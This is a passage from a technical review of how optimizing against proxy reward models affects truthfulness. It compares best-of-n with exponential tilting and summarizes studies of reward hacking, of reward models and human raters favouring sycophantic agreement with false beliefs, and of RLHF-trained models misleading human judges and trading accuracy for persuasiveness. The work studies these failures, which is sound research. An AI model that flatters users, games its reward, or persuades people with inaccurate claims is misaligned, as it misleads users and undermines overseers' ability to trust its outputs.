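where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum is the square-root limit above. The second implies that a KL budget beyond log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the limit any further. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the useful budget.

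The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. A small Qwen model generated 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts, and the researchers applied both best-of-n and exponential tilting to these same pools of answers. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across the values of n or β they tried.

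The peak gain rose almost linearly with √(log M) under both methods. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless preferences, a linear fit explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under tilting. For the largest, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies explained between 94.7% and 96.3%, slightly below the 97% to 99% given in the abstract.

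The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √(log M) from log M less clearly, because the two functions have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation without noise and fitted slightly better than √(log M) with noise. √(log M) fitted consistently better only in the noiseless experiments with the two larger proxies.

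In these results, the peak gain depends on the amount of data in nearly the same way under best-of-n and tilting. The reported fits do not compare the two methods at equal KL divergence, so they do not test the conversion table. Tilting a finite pool of answers also only approximates tilting the base policy. For Gaussian proxy scores, 8,192 answers are enough to estimate Z to within 10% only up to about βσ = 2.1, or a KL divergence of 2.2 nats.

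The gold rewards were not quite Gaussian. On the four prompts the researchers examined in detail, the longer tail lay below the mean, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Such a distribution has fewer exceptionally good answers than a Gaussian with the same variance, so strong optimization should gain less than σ√(2K) even with a perfect proxy.

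## True against false answers under best-of-n

Best-of-n and tilting can have the same KL divergence from the base policy and still return different proportions of true answers. Tilting weights an answer by its score, while best-of-n weights it by its rank. For best-of-n, we therefore have to compare true and false answers by their quantiles.

### Comparing the classes by quantile

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at base quantile U by n·U^(n−1). Write E_T for an average over the base policy's true answers and E_F for an average over its false ones. The share of true answers is then

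true share under best-of-n = p · n · E_T[U^(n−1)].

In Theorem 3, Shapira and colleagues give the change in the average of any bounded property g as n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)), with the covariance taken under the base policy. If g is 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, this becomes

change in the share of true answers = n · p(1 − p)(E_T[U^(n−1)] − E_F[U^(n−1)]).

Over all base answers, U^(n−1) averages 1/n, so best-of-n raises the total probability of true answers when their average U^(n−1) is above 1/n. The formula for tilting has the same form, with exp(βr) in place of U^(n−1) and Z in place of 1/n.

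As under tilting, if the scores of true answers first-order stochastically dominate those of false answers, true answers gain at every n, because U^(n−1) never decreases as the score rises. But under best-of-n, the log-odds shift also depends on the base share p. The shift under tilting, L(β), depends only on the score distributions within the two classes, while U measures where an answer's score ranks among all base answers, so it changes with the mix of true and false answers.

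### Disagreement from the first step

With n = 2, the sample contains one true and one false answer with probability 2p(1 − p). If a is the probability that a random true answer outscores a random false one, the share of true answers changes by

p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

The second draw therefore raises the probability of a true answer exactly when true answers score higher in more than half of these comparisons. A weak tilt raises it when true answers have the higher mean score. The two conditions agree for Gaussian scores but can differ for skewed ones.

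Suppose that half of the base policy's answers are true and all of the true answers score 0.5. Of the false answers, 80% score 0.4 and 20% score 1.0. A true answer outscores a false one in 80% of comparisons, but the false answers' mean score is 0.52, so true answers have an average edge of −0.02. Because exp(βr) is convex in r, its mean over false answers, M_F, is at least exp(0.52β), which exceeds its mean over true answers, M_T = exp(0.5β), for every positive β. Tilting therefore always lowers the true share, from 50% to 48.7% at β = 1 and 25.5% at β = 5.

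Best-of-n returns a true answer if the sample contains at least one true answer and no false answer scoring 1.0. The probability of this is 0.9ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ. The true share rises to 65% at n = 2 and 66.5% at n = 3, then falls to 52.7% at n = 6 and 47.7% at n = 7. Lowering the top score from 1.0 to 0.55 would leave these figures unchanged because the order of the answers stays the same, but it would raise the average edge to +0.07, so a weak tilt would then favor truth.

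The n at which the true share falls below its starting value depends on that starting value. If 90% of base answers are true, this happens at n = 6, where the true share is 88.6%. With equal base shares of true and false answers, best-of-6 still raises the true share.

Swapping the labels produces the opposite disagreement. If the true answers score 0.4 or 1.0 and every false answer scores 0.5, tilting raises the true share at every β, but best-of-2 lowers it to 35%. The true answers here are ahead in the increasing convex order, so being ahead in that order guarantees a gain under tilting but not under best-of-n.

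These examples contain ties, which the proof of Theorem 3 rules out. If we set U = 0.9 for every true answer and U = 1 for the best false ones, the formula would wrongly predict that true answers gain up to n = 16. The formula works if we spread each group of tied answers evenly over the quantiles it occupies, which amounts to breaking ties at random. True answers then occupy the quantiles from 0.4 to 0.9. At n = 2, their average is 0.65, compared with 0.35 for false answers.

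### The best true answer against the best false one

For large n, Yano and colleagues compare the highest score among the true answers with the highest among the false ones. Best-of-n returns a true answer exactly when the best true answer scores higher. A sample of n answers contains about np true ones and n(1 − p) false ones. As n grows, both of these top scores move into the upper tails of their classes' score distributions, so the average scores matter less.

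By extreme value theory, for most common continuous distributions, the highest of m draws, minus a typical value b(m) and divided by a typical spread a(m), approaches one of three limiting distributions, depending on the upper tail. Gaussian tails lead to the Gumbel distribution, power-law tails to the Fréchet and many bounded scores to the Weibull. The true share then depends on the gap between the two classes' typical maxima, relative to their spreads. It approaches 100% if the true answers' relative lead grows without limit, and zero if the false answers' lead does. If the relative gap and the ratio of the spreads both settle at finite values, the true share settles between zero and 100%.

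This limit and the direction of the first step, from n = 1 to n = 2, give the four phases that Yano and colleagues distinguish. Each has a Gaussian example, where the second number in N(·, ·) is the variance:

| First step | Limit for large n | Typical course of the true share | True scores | False scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 100% | Rises throughout | N(0.5, 1) | N(0, 1) |
| Down | 100% | Falls, then recovers | N(0, 1.5) | N(0.5, 1) |
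| Up | 0% | Rises, then falls | N(0.5, 1) | N(0, 1.5) |
| Down | 0% | Falls throughout | N(0, 1) | N(0.5, 1.5) |

Yano and colleagues call an early rise followed by a late fall reward hacking. For Gaussian scores, this pattern requires both δ and v to be positive, as does a reversal under tilting, and the base share does not affect which class eventually dominates.

Best-of-n can increase the share of true answers even when scores have heavy tails. If true answers exceed a score x with probability x⁻² and false ones with probability x⁻³, the highest score among k true answers grows roughly as k^(1/2), and the highest among k false answers as k^(1/3). The probability that best-of-n selects a true answer therefore approaches 100% as n grows, although no tilted policy exists for these scores.

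Even when best-of-n returns a true answer almost surely in the limit, its failure rate can fall slowly as n grows. A selector that recognized every true answer would fail only when the sample contained none, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Yano and colleagues show that with Gaussian scores and a larger variance among true answers, the failure rate shrinks only as a power of n, apart from factors that change more slowly. They derive the exponent in an appendix without using the extreme-value approximation, and it equals the ratio of the true variance to the false variance, minus one. In the table's second example the exponent is 0.5, so halving the leading factor takes four times as many samples. With equal base shares, best-of-1,024 still returns a false answer about 38% of the time.

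### The main Gaussian example

In the main example, half of the base answers are true, true scores follow N(0.5, 1) and false scores follow N(0, 1.5). Numerical integration gives the true share under best-of-n, shown here beside the share under the tilt with the same KL divergence from the base policy:

| n | KL (nats) | True share, best-of-n | True share, tilting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
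| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 56.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 58.7% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 57.6% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 55.4% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 52.6% | 46.7% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 49.3% | 43.2% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 37.8% | 32.8% |

Best-of-n reaches its highest true share, 59.0%, at n = 6. By 2.5 nats, tilting has returned to the base share of 50%, but best-of-n stays above it until about n = 110, or 3.7 nats. The two methods can therefore produce different shares of true answers at the same KL budget, and a reversal point measured for one does not give the reversal point for the other.

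The difference comes from answers scoring above 3.15, which are more often false than true. They make up about 0.45% of the base policy's answers, 14% of those from best-of-32 and 35% of those from the matching tilt. The tilt's share is larger because only best-of-n caps how much more common an answer can become.

Best-of-n does not always produce a larger share of true answers than tilting. Swapping the true and false labels gives the table's second Gaussian example, where most of the highest-scoring answers are true. At 2.5 nats, the true share is then 50.0% under tilting and 44.6% under best-of-32.

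### The crossover formula

Yano and colleagues estimate when the best false answer catches up with the best true one. To a first approximation, the highest of n Gaussian scores is μ + σ√(2 log n). Equating this for the two classes gives

n* = exp(δ² / (2(σ_F − σ_T)²)),

where σ_T and σ_F are the standard deviations of true and false scores. In the main example σ_F − σ_T is about 0.225, so n* is about 12. But at n = 12 the true share is still about 58%, and it crosses 50% only near n = 110.

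The main cause is that √(2 log n) is too high an estimate of the maximum. The false answers catch up when both maxima are 0.5/0.225, or about 2.22, standard deviations above their class means. The expression √(2 log n) reaches 2.22 at n = 12, but the highest of 12 Gaussian draws is on average only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A fuller approximation, which Yano and colleagues state earlier in the paper but leave out of the crossover formula, puts the typical maximum of k standard Gaussian draws at

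√(2 log k) − (log log k + log 4π) / (2√(2 log k)).

The omitted term changes slowly with k, but for 55 draws it lowers the estimate of the maximum from 2.83 to 2.14. A modest error in the maximum becomes a large error in n, because n has to grow exponentially to raise the maximum. The formula also uses n draws for each class, but with equal base shares each class gets only about n/2. Correcting both errors raises the estimate of n at the crossing from 12 to about 137. The exact medians of the two maxima are equal at n = 106, close to the actual crossing.

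Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order scale, not the exact best n, and report that it matched the best n well in simulations with Gaussian scores. Here n* is twice the best n and about a ninth of the n at which truth loses its gain. It captures how strongly the crossover depends on δ and the difference in spread, but it should not be used as the threshold between truth gaining and losing.

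### The share of true answers at each quantile

A single curve contains everything that best-of-n can do to the true share. Let Q(u) be the fraction of base answers at quantile u that are true. Then, as Gui and colleagues write it,

true share under best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

They credit this quantile identity to earlier work, including that of Khalaf and colleagues, and use it to find the effect of one more sample:

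change from n to n + 1 = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The new draw matters only if it beats the best of the first n, in which case the chance of a true answer changes by the difference in Q between their quantiles. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the previous best lies below u and the new draw above it. This factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of the second draw depends mostly on how Q changes around the middle of the ranking, and the effect of the hundredth depends mostly on how Q changes around the top 1%.

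Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that the true share, as a function of n, changes direction at most as many times as Q does. If Q never falls, drawing more samples never lowers the true share. If Q rises and then falls, the true share has at most one peak.

The theorem fills a gap in the four phases, since the first step and the limit alone do not determine how Q changes in between. For two Gaussian classes, the log-odds that an answer with score s is true are a quadratic function of s, so Q changes direction at most once. The typical courses in the table of phases are therefore the only possible ones for Gaussian scores. But Gui and colleagues note that a curve averaged over prompts can change direction several times if easy prompts peak at one quantile and hard prompts at another.

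In the main example, Q reaches its maximum of 61% at a score of 1.5, the 87th percentile of base answers. Q falls below 50% at about the 99.5th percentile and then approaches zero. Gui and colleagues suggest that a feature of Q at quantile u has its greatest effect near n = u/(1 − u). This gives n = 6.4 for the maximum of Q, close to the best n of 6.

### How the tail of the errors sets the limit

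To explain the shape of Q, Gui and colleagues model an answer's score as its true quality plus an error. When only truth counts, quality is 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, and an error that is independent of truth amounts to a fixed bonus of one point for true answers. Define the slope ψ(t) as the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls at t. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds that an answer scoring s is true = log(p/(1 − p)) + ∫ ψ(t) dt, with t running from s − 1 to s.

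A false answer needs an error of s to reach that score, while a true answer needs only s − 1. The integral measures how much rarer the larger error is. The integral's behavior at high scores determines the limit of best-of-n as n grows.

With Gaussian errors, ψ grows in proportion to t, so the larger an error is, the rarer it is relative to a slightly smaller one. The highest-scoring answers are therefore almost certainly true, and the true share slowly approaches 100% as n grows. If the bonus is half a standard deviation and base shares are equal, the true share is about 84% at n = 1,000 and 92% at n = 1,000,000.

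With Laplace errors of scale b, ψ is constant at 1/b in the upper tail. Best-of-n can therefore multiply the odds of a true answer by at most exp(1/b). If b = 1 and the base policy gives true and false answers equal shares, the share of true answers levels off at 73%. Tilting has the same ceiling, because it multiplies the odds by exp(β) and the tilted policy exists only for β below 1/b. Yano and colleagues expect such intermediate limits to be very rare in practice, because Gaussian scores produce one only if the two classes have identical distributions. That argument depends on the Gaussian assumption, since with Laplace errors an ordinary score advantage for true answers also produces an intermediate limit.

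With heavy-tailed errors, ψ falls toward zero. An error of s is then almost as common as one of s − 1, so the true share returns to p as n grows. Kwa and colleagues found the same limit for selection above a threshold. The share rises before it returns to p, so it peaks at a finite n. For equal base shares and Student's t errors, which have power-law tails, Gui and colleagues calculate that this best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five. The scale of the errors has little effect on these values.

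Gui and colleagues also show that if the error is independent and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, Q never falls and more samples never reduce the true share. For any other independent error density, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be true over part of the range of scores for some size of bonus.

If the reward gives true answers a fixed bonus and its errors are independent of truth, best-of-n cannot push the share of true answers below the base policy's share, p, because the scores of true answers first-order stochastically dominate those of false ones. So if best-of-n returns true answers to a prompt less often than the base policy does, and the difference is too large to be chance, the reward's errors on that prompt must depend on whether the answer is true.

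### When the size of the error depends on truth

Let true scores have mean μ_T and standard deviation σ_T, and false scores μ_F and σ_F, with both distributions Gaussian. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at score s is

(s²/2)(1/σ_F² − 1/σ_T²) + s(μ_T/σ_T² − μ_F/σ_F²) + a constant.

The s² term depends only on the spreads, and the means affect only the s term and the constant, so at high scores a difference in spread outweighs a difference in means. In the main example the expression is −s²/6 + s/2 + 0.08, which is negative for s above about 3.15.

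Gui and colleagues extend this to scores whose log-density falls as a power of the score. The class with the heavier type of tail dominates the highest scores. If both classes have the same type of tail, the class with the larger scale dominates, and a difference in means matters only if the scales are also equal. Best-of-n can therefore select almost no true answers when n is large, even if true answers score higher throughout the bulk of the distribution.

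How soon such a tail matters depends on how rare it is. Gui and colleagues show that if two versions of Q differ only above quantile 1 − ε, the shares of true answers they give differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000, the share under best-of-64 can change by at most 0.64 percentage points. Measuring the curve up to a given n therefore cannot rule out a decline at larger n.

Tilting has no comparable protection. Suppose one in 10,000 answers from the base policy is false and scores 8 points above the rest, which all score about the same. Best-of-64 returns such an answer at most 0.64% of the time, but the tilted policy at β = 2 does so 99.9% of the time.

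## What has been measured in reward models and human raters

The examples so far used invented score distributions. Real distributions are easiest to collect from reward models, because a computer can score thousands of answers to the same prompt and, on tasks with a known solution, mark each answer right or wrong. Human approval is more expensive to measure, and the evidence about it takes a different form.

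### Which answers score higher on average

Shapira and colleagues measured how reward models score agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They used SycophancyEval, a collection of factual questions rewritten so that the user signals an opinion. In one format, the user asks a question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and tentatively suggests that it can. In the other, the user objects to an answer the model has already given and asks whether it is sure.

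Each prompt had 128 answers, half from a model with a standing instruction to support the user's stance and half from the same model with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. Their developers had trained all three on human comparisons, not on feedback from other AI models.

Answers that agreed with the user had a higher mean score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and corrections scored higher on the rest. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was similar across all three reward models and the source datasets, and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer.

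The answers are not samples from a base policy, because the model was instructed to produce them, and the log-odds shift L(β) depends on the answers a base policy would give. The instruction to agree also told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made its answers more assertive than ordinary agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that the reward models may have been responding partly to this style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. With 64 answers of each kind, the gap between the means has a standard error of about 0.18 standard deviations, so the sign of a small gap could be due to chance.

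An answer that agrees with the user also isn't always false, and a correction can itself be wrong. One of the paper's example prompts asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and agreeing with that isn't a factual error.

Yano and colleagues checked the correctness of ordinary samples from a public dataset, which has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that attempted it. The problems come from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems), MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming). Six reward models from the top of a public ranking scored the answers.

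Incorrect answers had the higher mean score in only 11.1% of cases, compared with the 30 to 40% for agreement. The difference is unsurprising, since the users in SycophancyEval push for a particular answer and the users in these datasets do not. But the reward models and the methods of producing answers also differ, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of that pressure.

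### Spread and skewness

The next table gives the statistics that Yano and colleagues report for six reward models on three sets of answers. In each pair, the first number is for correct answers and the second for incorrect ones. Positive skewness means a longer upper tail.

The last column, calculated here from the means and variances, is the correct answers' lead in mean score divided by how much larger the incorrect answers' standard deviation is. If scores are Gaussian, the best correct and best incorrect answers tie when each is this many standard deviations above its class's mean. At any larger number of standard deviations, the incorrect answer scores higher.

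| Answers | Reward model | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Height of tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | RAMO | −2.8 / −4 | 0.49 / 1.4 | −1.1 / −0.97 | 2.5 |
| | Allen AI RB2 | 0.42 / −0.86 | 0.37 / 1.3 | −1.6 / −1.2 | 2.4 |
| | Skywork Llama 8B | 11 / 5.7 | 22 / 28 | 0.32 / −0.41 | 8.8 |
| | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 4.2 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 5.3 | −0.98 / −0.77 | 3.4 |
| | Skywork Qwen 4B | 11 / 7.8 | 1.9 / 6.3 | −1 / −1.1 | 2.8 |
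| | Skywork Qwen 8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | −1.2 / −0.89 | 3.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | RAMO | −2.1 / −3.2 | 2 / 4.3 | −1.6 / −1.3 | 1.7 |
| | Allen AI RB2 | −0.069 / −1 | 0.87 / 1.8 | −1.1 / −0.89 | 2.3 |
| | Skywork Llama 8B | 18 / 11 | 53 / 74 | −0.22 / 0.41 | 5.3 |
| | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 6.1 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 8.1 | −1 / −0.8 | 2.9 |
| | Skywork Qwen 4B | 17 / 11 | 35 / 22 | 0.033 / 0.39 | none |
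| | Skywork Qwen 8B | 8.3 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 12 | −0.94 / −0.89 | 4.5 |
| MATH, Pythia 12B | RAMO | −5.4 / −7.3 | 3.7 / 6.9 | −0.38 / −0.41 | 2.7 |
| | Allen AI RB2 | −3.8 / −5.3 | 2.3 / 2.5 | 0.022 / 0.35 | over 10 |
| | Skywork Llama 8B | 0.29 / −6.1 | 42 / 48 | −0.032 / −0.0075 | over 10 |
| | Skywork Qwen 1.7B | −0.93 / −4.2 | 9.6 / 11 | −0.13 / 0.24 | over 10 |
| | Skywork Qwen 4B | 5.3 / 1.2 | 17 / 15 | 0.15 / 0.33 | none |
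| | Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.78 / −5.2 | 19 / 20 | −0.2 / 0.3 | over 10 |

Correct answers have the higher mean in all 18 rows, and incorrect answers have the larger variance in 16. The two exceptions are the rows for Skywork Qwen 4B on the two sets of MATH answers. Each row summarizes a whole dataset, so it does not give L(β) for any single prompt.

Yano and colleagues found that on 70.8% of problems, correct answers had the higher mean score and incorrect answers had the larger variance. With Gaussian scores, this combination makes accuracy under best-of-n rise and then fall as n grows. The paper's other percentages imply that on another 9.7% of problems, incorrect answers had the higher mean and at least as large a variance. If scores were exactly Gaussian, best-of-n with a large enough n would therefore return almost only wrong answers on about four in five problems.

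That point may be far beyond any practical n. The highest of 10,000 Gaussian draws is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the tie is below that height in only nine of the 18 rows. RAMO's scores tie at 2.7 standard deviations or less on all three sets of answers, which fits the paper's remark that reward hacking is particularly frequent with that model.

Low scores also increase the variance, but they don't lead the policy to favor incorrect answers. In ten of the twelve rows for Llama 3, the incorrect answers have negative skewness, so part of their extra variance comes from answers that the reward model scores very low. The effect can be large, as with Skywork Qwen 8B on GSM8K, where the third cumulant of the scores (the skewness times the cube of the standard deviation) is about −18 for incorrect answers and −4 for correct ones. In the expansion of L(β), this difference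 favors correct answers and delays the reversal that the variances alone would predict.

The answers from Pythia, a weaker model, show the opposite pattern. Correct and incorrect answers mostly have similar variances, but the incorrect answers have higher skewness for five of the six reward models, so their upper tail may be longer than expected from the variances alone.

Yano and colleagues also tested how well standard curves fit the Pythia scores. For Skywork Qwen 1.7B, a Gaussian passed the test for 45% of the sets of correct scores and 23% of the sets of incorrect ones. A skewed Gaussian passed for 65% and 43%. With thousands of scores, a test can reject a curve over small discrepancies, so a Gaussian that fails may still be useful.

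### What happened as n grew

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in mean score between agreeing with a user's false belief and correcting it predicts how the rate of agreement changes. They split the prompts by which of the two had the higher mean score, then ran best-of-n on answers from a separate model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions. As n grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had the higher mean score and less common on prompts where correction did.

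This partly answers the objection that the original answers came from instructions, because the gap kept its sign in answers that a different model gave without instructions. However, the test compared groups of prompts, so it is weaker evidence about how reliable the prediction is for any one prompt. It also doesn't show how far the trend would continue. The skewness varies across the three prompts whose score distributions the paper plots, so the class with the higher mean need not have the longer upper tail.

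The study also compared the Llama model with a version that its developers had trained further with PPO. The PPO version agreed with false beliefs more often. The average gaps do not explain this by themselves, because they favored correction on most prompts. A few large gaps could have outweighed many small ones, or the reward used in PPO training may have differed from the three reward models in the study. One pair of models is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

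For the mathematics and programming problems, Yano and colleagues repeatedly drew n answers from each pool of 10,000 and recorded how often the top-scoring one was correct. The table shows the results for all problems and for the subset in which they identified reward hacking:

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Hacking subset, n = 32 | Hacking subset, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
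| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Across all problems, accuracy with each of these reward models was still rising at n = 8,192, but multiplying the number of samples by 256 added only about 3 to 6 percentage points.

The researchers chose the hacking subset because it contains such failures, so its fall in accuracy shows how much damage heavy selection can do, but not how common that damage is. The steepness of the fall is also partly due to the size of the pools. For all four reward models, accuracy in the subset fell more between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192 than over any earlier doubling. At n = 8,192, more than half of the simulated samples include the highest-scoring answer in the pool, so the result for each problem depends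 mostly on whether that one answer is correct. Fresh samples from the model could produce a different top answer.

### Failures in code generation

Gui and colleagues looked for declines across a wider range of tasks, using much smaller pools. They mainly used Preference Proxy Evaluations, a public benchmark with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four models including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It covers mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, with about 500 prompts per task. They tested 13 reward models on each of the five tasks, for a total of 65 combinations.

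In six of the combinations, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+, the four highest-scoring answers were less accurate than the average of all 32 answers. For the other seven reward models, the top four answers on the same programs were at least as accurate as the average.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 2 | 4.3 |
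| Starling 7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1 | 7.6 |

The evidence is weaker for Skywork Llama 8B and InternLM2 1.8B, whose losses were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nemotron had a loss even though it is by far the largest of the six models.

In most of these failures, accuracy did not rise before it fell. With four of the reward models, it was highest at n = 1, so even a second sample lowered it. Starling ranked a correct program above an incorrect one in only 38.7% of comparisons, worse than guessing. Only Eurus met the researchers' strict definition of a downturn, which requires accuracy to peak at an intermediate n and then fall by more than chance is likely to explain.

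The incorrect programs with high scores were about 13% longer and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include documentation. Gui and colleagues report these differences without claiming that they caused the high scores. To check the method, they also scored answers with a deliberately shallow rule based on verbosity. The answers this rule scored highest were worse than average on all five tasks.

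The failures depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus lost 1.1 percentage points from its peak on programs by Llama 3 8B and 17.8 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also had a bad upper tail on programs by some models and a good one on programs by others. A developer who tests a reward model on one base policy therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

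### The MATH-500 case

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B to generate 256 answers to each of 500 MATH and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored the answers, first with the question included and then without it. With the question included, none of the eight combinations of reward model and task had a statistically supported downturn.

With one reward model, Tulu 3 8B, accuracy on MATH fell when the question was missing: it peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1% of answers were 3.1 points less accurate than average without the question, but 5.4 points more accurate than average with it.

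Two controls count against the explanation that the reward model failed because it lacked the right question. Replacing the question with a note that it had been omitted reduced the drop to 0.8 points, and pairing each answer with the wrong question gave a drop of 1.0 point. Neither drop was statistically supported. The original answer-only format had also put the answer where the user's message normally goes, which may explain much of the failure. The case is therefore better evidence that a reward model's upper tail is sensitive to its input than that missing questions cause reversals.

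### Why wide spreads and few downturns are compatible

The 70.8% figure from Yano and colleagues is the share of individual problems on which two statistics have a certain pattern. Gui and colleagues instead counted observed declines in accuracy averaged over hundreds of prompts, and found one strict downturn in 65 combinations. These results don't conflict, and the studies agree on average accuracy, since overall accuracy in the larger pools also kept rising.

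A pool of 32 answers is also too small to reveal many reversals. If the best answers of each class tie at 2.5 standard deviations above their means, it takes about 110 draws from each class to have an even chance that the highest reaches that level, far more than the benchmark pools contain. A decline can begin earlier, but it may be too small to detect. In the main Gaussian example, the share of true answers falls by 3.6 percentage points between n = 6 and n = 32. The interval around the loss for Eurus extended about 4 points in each direction, so with a similar interval, a 3.6-point drop would not count as a downturn.

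The tasks and reward models also differ. The table of means and variances covers only mathematics, while all six failures in the smaller pools involve code. The thirteen reward models come from a benchmark released in 2024, and the six in the other study ranked near the top of a 2025 list.

Skywork Qwen 4B appears in both studies, and its results give some reason to think that the studies are measuring the same thing. In the larger pools, it was the only reward model whose scores varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones on MATH. On GSM8K, its scores varied more among incorrect answers. In the MATH-500 experiment, when the question was included, it was the only one of the four reward models with which accuracy was still at its maximum at n = 256. On GSM8K, its accuracy peaked at n = 24, although the later drop was only 0.3 points and could be chance. Different models wrote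 the answers in the two studies, so the match is suggestive at most.

### Human approval of true and false answers

A reward model can mispredict what people would approve of, so its score distributions are indirect evidence about raters. Developers may also train reward models on more than human judgments. The paper that introduced the Skywork models describes how people and AI curated the preference data together.

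Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues (2024) that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They suggest two causes for this bias. A rater may find agreement more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

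*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al.) is one of two papers from 2024 that are often cited on opposite sides of the question of whether optimizing for human approval harms truth. In the study, people had a few minutes to judge whether answers from models before and after RLHF were correct. The tasks were questions about long passages and programming problems. RLHF made the models more convincing but not more often correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passage questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

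Higher approval for wrong answers does not by itself show that wrong answers have become more common, because a tilt raises the mean score within each class, true or false, whenever the scores in that class vary. The average approval of false answers therefore rises even if true answers are gaining share. Correctness measures that share, and it did not improve, so a developer who relied on the raters would have wrongly concluded that the model had made progress.

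Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that optimizing debaters to be more persuasive made judges better at identifying the correct answer. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge could not read. Debate itself also improved accuracy. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Judges that were weaker language models than the debaters did so 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one.

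The results are compatible because the judge's task was different. In a debate, an opponent can attack a persuasive falsehood, and the side with the correct answer has better evidence in the passage. A rater who sees only one answer doesn't get to compare arguments this way. Each debater was also assigned an answer, so optimization could not change how often a model argued for the truth, whereas in RLHF it can. Training models to persuade may therefore favor truth when an opponent argues the other side, but not when a model answers alone.

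### Persuasion and accuracy since 2025

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) later measured political persuasion in conversations with many more people. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a central finding was that the models and prompts that persuaded most also made less accurate claims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in the same research, the factual richness of the answers mattered more than personalization or model size.

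These findings suggest how rewarding persuasion can reduce accuracy even when people respond to evidence. If answers with more factual claims are more persuasive, they earn more reward, and a model that runs short of accurate claims can add inaccurate ones. A model with more accurate claims available would not face the same trade-off.

The 2026 transparency study is one such case. Its chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 research, and 95.7% of them scored above the accuracy threshold. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* concludes that inaccurate claims were not the main source of the persuasion it observed. The paper suggests that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss of accuracy, but it tested only one model at one point in time and does not treat the result as contradicting the earlier finding.

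Even with the 95.7% figure, a chatbot could still give many false answers if a single inaccurate claim makes an answer false. If each claim independently had a 4.3% chance of being inaccurate, about half of all replies with 16 claims would contain at least one inaccurate claim.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seemed to come from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

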